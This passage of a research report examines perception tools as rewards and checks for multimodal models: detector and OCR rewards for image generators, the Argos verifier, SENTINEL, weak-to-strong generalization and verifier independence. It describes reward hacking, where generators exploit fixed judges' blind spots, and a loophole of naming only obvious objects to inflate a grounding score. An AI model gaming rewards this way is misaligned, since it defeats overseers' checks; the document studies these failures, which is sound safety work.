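| Detector and HPS | 37.9 | 48.1 | 51.6 | 57.0 |
| Detector, HPS and artifact reward | 40.1 | 57.7 | 52.3 | 64.7 |

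The artifact reward mainly improved realism, by 7 to 15 points in these comparisons. When added to HPS or to the mixture, it also made the images somewhat less beautiful, as judged by GPT-4o, probably because it discouraged exaggerated colour.

The table also complicates the account of reward hacking. For the small model, training on the detector alone improved the overall score by 5 points and realism by 5.5, although the automatic quality measures had fallen during training. No people rated the trained models' images, so it is unclear which result is closer to human judgment. The score from the artifact reward also failed to rise under the other rewards, rather than falling, so some of the distortions may have come from the original Janus-Pro and the detector may simply not have removed them.

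For the large model, the same detector reward did not improve overall results and lowered realism by 3 points. In the experiments on written descriptions, tools also helped a weak model but not a stronger one. With only two model sizes here, the difference could be chance. Combining the detector with HPS clearly helped the large model, even though each reward alone left it no better or slightly worse. A detector can therefore still be a useful part of a reward when another part limits the damage.

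The artifact reward is itself a fixed judge, and one built from a generalist. Longer training could find its blind spots too.

### Rewarding text that OCR can read

An OCR reward scores how well the text in a generated image matches the text the prompt requested. Mao and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 on this reward and raised its text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91, but expert raters found the images less attractive and lower in quality than the original model's. Using PickScore, a network trained on human preferences, as the reward instead made the images more attractive but also lowered their quality.

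A common remedy is to penalise the generator for moving too far from its original behaviour. This limits both the damage and the learning, and text accuracy reached only 0.80. Rewarding OCR and PickScore together kept text accuracy at 0.91, but PickScore was 21.60, slightly below the untrained model's 21.70.

Mao and colleagues instead combined the OCR reward with a measure of how closely each image resembled good reference images for the same prompt. Text accuracy again reached 0.91, and raters found the images more beautiful than those from OCR-only training in 85.3% of comparisons. They also found that the images followed the prompt better than the original model's in 77.6% of comparisons, so the gain in text accuracy was not just an artifact of the OCR score. The images were still somewhat less beautiful than the original model's.

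The researchers could also update learned rewards such as PickScore during training. Whenever the generator's images scored higher on average than the reference images, they took this as a sign of reward hacking and retrained PickScore to tell the two apart. OCR follows fixed rules, so it can't be retrained in this way.

Another reward was based on the images alone. It uses DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, unlike the similarly named Grounding DINO, which is an object detector. A small classifier on top of DINOv2 learns to distinguish reference images from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the classifier labels as references. This raised text accuracy only from 0.59 to 0.69, but it improved beauty, quality and agreement with the prompt in the human comparisons. It also raised the GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.69. The OCR reward improved text accuracy much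 more, but it had more side effects.

All these repairs needed good reference images. Mao and colleagues took theirs from Qwen-Image, a newer generator that people had rated well above Stable Diffusion 3 on GenEval's prompts. A developer training the best available generator would have no better one to take images from. They could use photographs or human artwork instead, but these are harder to match to arbitrary prompts.

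### A verifier that chooses its tools

The rewards described so far apply the same check to every example. Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, describe Argos, a generalist model that chooses checks to suit each answer. Argos helps train another generalist, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to answer questions about images and videos and to give coordinates for the objects it mentions in its reasoning.

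For a photograph, a detector looks for each named object and a segmentation model outlines it. The point earns 1 if it falls inside the outline and 0 otherwise. Detectors often fail on charts and maps, so a model trained to point at things replaces the detector for those images. Other functions compare the final answer with the known correct one by exact match, numerical closeness or meaning. A larger model also estimates how well the reasoning supports the answer.

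Argos gives no credit for the points unless the answer is right. With the weights that Tan and colleagues chose, a correct answer earns

reward = (1 + G + 0.1 × Q) / 2.1

where G is the share of points inside their outlines and Q is the score for the reasoning. A correct answer with three of four points right and Q = 0.9 earns 0.88. With no points right it earns 0.52, and a wrong answer earns 0 even if every point is right. The tools can therefore halve the reward for a correct answer but can't make a wrong one look good. A loophole remains, since the model can raise G by mentioning only large, obvious objects.

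Tan and colleagues tested the parts of the reward by training three versions of the model on about 1,500 examples and comparing them on eight benchmarks. Adding the point check to a reward for correct answers improved four results, worsened three and left one unchanged, for an average gain of 0.2 percentage points. Adding the larger model's score for reasoning raised the average by another 0.8 percentage points. In a separate comparison, training only on correct answers quickly made the model's points less accurate and lowered its accuracy on new kinds of questions. The tools seem to keep the model's stated evidence tied to the image, which makes its answers easier to check, but they do little to make those answers more accurate.

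Argos also depends on known answers, which are missing in the cases where oversight matters most.

### Description models trained on detectors' preferences

A detector can instead label training examples once, before training starts. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with their SENTINEL method in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*. They had noticed that hallucinations become more common later in a description, and that removing one early makes later ones less likely.

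SENTINEL has LLaVA-1.5 generate several candidates for the next sentence of an image description. A parser extracts the objects mentioned in each candidate, and two detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, look for them in the image. SENTINEL treats an object as real if both detectors find it and as hallucinated if neither does, and it ignores objects on which they disagree. It then pairs a sentence that mentions only real objects with one that mentions a hallucinated object, adds the first to the description, and repeats the process. Training on these pairs raises the probability of the first sentence in each pair relative to the second.

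Training the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA took about 8,600 pairs, from roughly 4,000 images and with no human labels. The share of its descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 52.7% to 4.3% on Object HalBench and from 35.5% to 14.6% on AMBER. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the share fell from 46.0% to 3.3% on Object HalBench and from 31.9% to 11.7% on AMBER. Accuracy on general visual questions hardly changed, and results on a science test and a broad test of visual conversation improved slightly.

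The choice of detector mattered a great deal. In one comparison, Peng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different detectors:

| Detector that labelled the training pairs | Descriptions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.7% |
| OmDet | 19.3% |
| Grounding DINO | 14.3% |
| YOLO-World | 12.3% |
| Grounding DINO and YOLO-World together | 6.6% |

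OmDet did worst, and Peng and colleagues note that it often finds objects that aren't there. They also tested what to do when the two detectors disagree. Ignoring the disputed objects, as the full method does, gave 4.3%, treating them as hallucinated gave 8.3%, and treating them as real gave 10.3%. Withholding a verdict therefore worked better than siding with either detector.

Detectors worked much better here than as live rewards for image generators, probably for two reasons. The model being trained does not control the photograph, so it can't draw something that only a detector would accept. The detectors also label a fixed set of sentences, which stops the model from repeatedly searching for wording they would mislabel.

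Object HalBench may favour the method because it tests common objects, which detectors find easily. A model can also reduce hallucinations by naming fewer things, and none of the AMBER rates that Peng and colleagues report measures how many real objects the descriptions leave out. GPT-4o-mini did rate the 7-billion-parameter model's descriptions as slightly more detailed after training (8.32 out of 10, against 8.21). *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) addresses the problem by adding a second reward, which uses the detector OWLv2 to favour descriptions that mention more of what is in the picture. That method steers a model while it writes, without retraining it.

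### When a student exceeds its supervisor

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can sometimes learn more than its supervisor knows, so training a strong generalist on a weaker tool's verdicts isn't necessarily pointless or harmful. Most of the paper's experiments used language models, but one used images.

The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The student was a simple classifier on top of features from DINO, a model trained on unlabeled images and the predecessor of DINOv2. The student reached 64.2% accuracy when trained only on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore closed 42% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the student's accuracy with correct labels. With a weaker set of DINO features, the student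 reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct labels, closing 58% of a much smaller gap.

A student can outperform its supervisor if the supervisor's errors follow no pattern that the student can learn. Suppose a supervisor labels 70% of vans "van" and gives the rest random labels. If the student's features group all vans together, the student learns the group's most common label, "van", and gets every van right. But suppose the supervisor instead labels vans "bus" whenever they are seen from the rear. A student that can tell front views from rear views will learn that mistake. Better features therefore help a student group similar objects, but they also help it learn systematic errors.

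Burns and colleagues saw both effects in their language experiments. Students often exceeded their supervisors, but their accuracy could peak early in training and then fall as they began to fit the supervisors' errors, especially when the supervisor was much weaker. Students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, the task closest to providing a reward.

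Perception tools often make systematic errors, for example on small objects, so a model trained on their labels is likely to copy those errors unless something removes the bad labels first. SENTINEL removes some of them by using a second detector. It leaves out labels that depend on only one of the two detectors, because these are more likely to reflect that detector's own biases. This cut the remaining hallucinations by about half or more.

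Other results from Peng and colleagues suggest that a student model can learn more than its tools test. The detectors checked only whether objects were present, but the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA's F1 scores on AMBER also rose for questions about attributes (from 64.0 to 67.6), numbers (69.9 to 74.8) and relations (67.7 to 70.6). Training also reduced hallucination more than using the same detector as a filter. When Grounding DINO chose among five candidate sentences as the model wrote without this training, 33.5% of descriptions still had a hallucinated object, compared with 14.3% after training on Grounding DINO's labels alone.

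This doesn't show that the student became better than the detector at finding objects. The filter can't help when all five candidates contain a hallucination, whereas training makes candidates with hallucinations rarer. A direct test would ask the trained model and both detectors the same questions about whether objects are present.

Carion and colleagues found a clearer case of label errors limiting a student model. They kept all pictures of food and drink out of the training data for one version of SAM 3 and for the models that verify its masks. They then trained that version on machine-made labels for such pictures. Unverified labels helped a little, but adding more of them did not make up for their errors. Labels that had passed the verifiers helped far more, and with enough of them SAM 3 caught up with a version trained on labels that people had helped to make.

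### Generalists that improve the tools

SAM 3's verifiers are generalist models, which reverses the usual arrangement of tools checking generalists. If a generalist can improve a tool, the tool may be able to keep up as generalists get stronger.

In *No Labels, No Problem*, Marsili and Gkixoari (2026) used GPT-5-mini to improve Grounding DINO. They lowered the detector's threshold to 0.2 so that it returned far too many boxes, and GPT-5-mini then removed bad ones in three steps:

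1. It looked at the whole picture with all the boxes drawn on it and removed those that obviously didn't match their labels or fitted badly.
2. It looked at an enlarged crop of each remaining box and judged whether the main object matched the label.
3. It looked at the whole picture again and removed duplicates.

In one picture, Grounding DINO labelled baseball caps as helmets. Such mistakes are hard negatives, wrong answers that closely resemble right ones, and a detector learns more from them than from easy cases. Marsili and Gkioxari trained Grounding DINO on the boxes that remained after filtering, 30,826 in 7,373 images.

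The labels had many errors. In a manual check of 100 samples, correct boxes made up 45% of all correct, false and missing boxes after the first step, 50% after the second and 75% after the third. The detector still improved. It was tested in a system that answers questions by writing short programs that call the detector and other tools. With the same programs, replacing the old detector with the new one raised accuracy from 67.6% to 75.9% on a counting test and from 61.8% to 69.5% on a test of spatial questions for robots. The detector's average precision on ordinary COCO photographs rose only from 48.4% to 48.7%.

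GPT-5-mini judged bounding boxes well, but the ones it drew were often misplaced or too large. This reverses the roles in the earlier proposal that a generalist should point to objects and a detector should check its answers.

The improved detector brought the system closer to GPT-5-mini, the detector's teacher, but the system still did worse than GPT-5-mini answering directly. GPT-5-mini alone scored 84.3% on the counting test and 76.3% on the robot test.

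SAM 3's data pipeline is much larger and relies more on people. In its first phase, people judged whether each proposed mask was good and whether the masks covered every matching object. They completed 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. Carion and colleagues used these judgments to train versions of the language model Llama 3.2 to make the same two decisions. These verifiers roughly doubled the pace, and the next phase added 122 million pairs. People then focused on the cases that failed verification.

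The verifiers can also correct SAM 3 directly. On a test where people score 72.8, SAM 3 alone scored 54.0. Using one verifier's estimate of whether an object was present, instead of SAM 3's own, raised the score to 61.2. Also removing the masks that the other verifier rejected raised it to 62.3. Together, the two changes closed 44% of the gap between SAM 3 and people.

A Llama-based system also proposed hard negatives, which are phrases for absent things that SAM 3 was likely to accept. SAM 3's score for judging whether something is present rose from 0.44 with no hard negatives in training to 0.68 with 30 per image, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A checker needs this ability to reject hallucinated objects. SAM 3 still made mistakes, such as accepting a teddy bear as a polar bear.

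### What the tool loses when a generalist trains it

A detector can improve without becoming a better check on the model that trained it. GPT-5-mini sometimes discarded correct boxes for very small objects, such as distant bicycles, and for similar objects that overlapped, such as two men on one motorcycle. A detector trained on the remaining boxes may learn to miss the same kinds of objects. It would then be less likely to catch the error if GPT-5-mini later described two men on a motorcycle as one.

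Here is a hypothetical case with 1,000 claims by a generalist, 50 of them false. The old tool rejects 25 of the false claims and 95 of the true ones. After the generalist helps train it, the tool rejects 15 of the false claims and 38 of the true ones:

| | Old tool | Retrained tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's verdicts that are right | 88.0% | 92.7% |
| False claims caught | 25 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| False alarms per false claim caught | 3.8 | 2.5 |
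| Accuracy of claims that pass | 97.2% | 96.3% |

The retrained tool is better by most benchmarks and wastes less of a reviewer's time, but it lets through ten more false claims because it no longer catches the errors it shares with its teacher. The opposite result is equally possible. If the generalist's hallucinations come from habits of language, training on hard negatives could make the detector reject them, and both the catch rate and the overall accuracy would rise.

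Neither Marsili and Gkixoari nor Carion and colleagues set out to measure this, since they wanted better tools rather than independent checks. Their methods differ in ways that matter for independence, though. GPT-5-mini's judgments went into the training data without human correction. SAM 3's verifiers were trained on human decisions, and people corrected many of the cases that failed. But a mask that both verifiers wrongly approve doesn't go to a person, so the errors the verifiers miss are the least likely to be corrected. The verifier that checks for missing objects also needed some new human labels before it worked well on new kinds of images.

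Using a small or older generalist as the verifier might make the tool less similar to the frontier model it will check, but would greatly reduce quality. When Marsili and Gkioxari needed a language model to judge programs in a related part of their system, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with human judgments in 87% of 100 cases, compared with 15% for Qwen3-8B and 7% for an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. A strong generalist from another developer is a more practical choice, although it may share some of the frontier model's errors.

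Developers can test whether a retrained tool has lost its independence by running the old and new versions on false claims from the generalist it will check. A standard detection benchmark could show an improvement whether or not it has.
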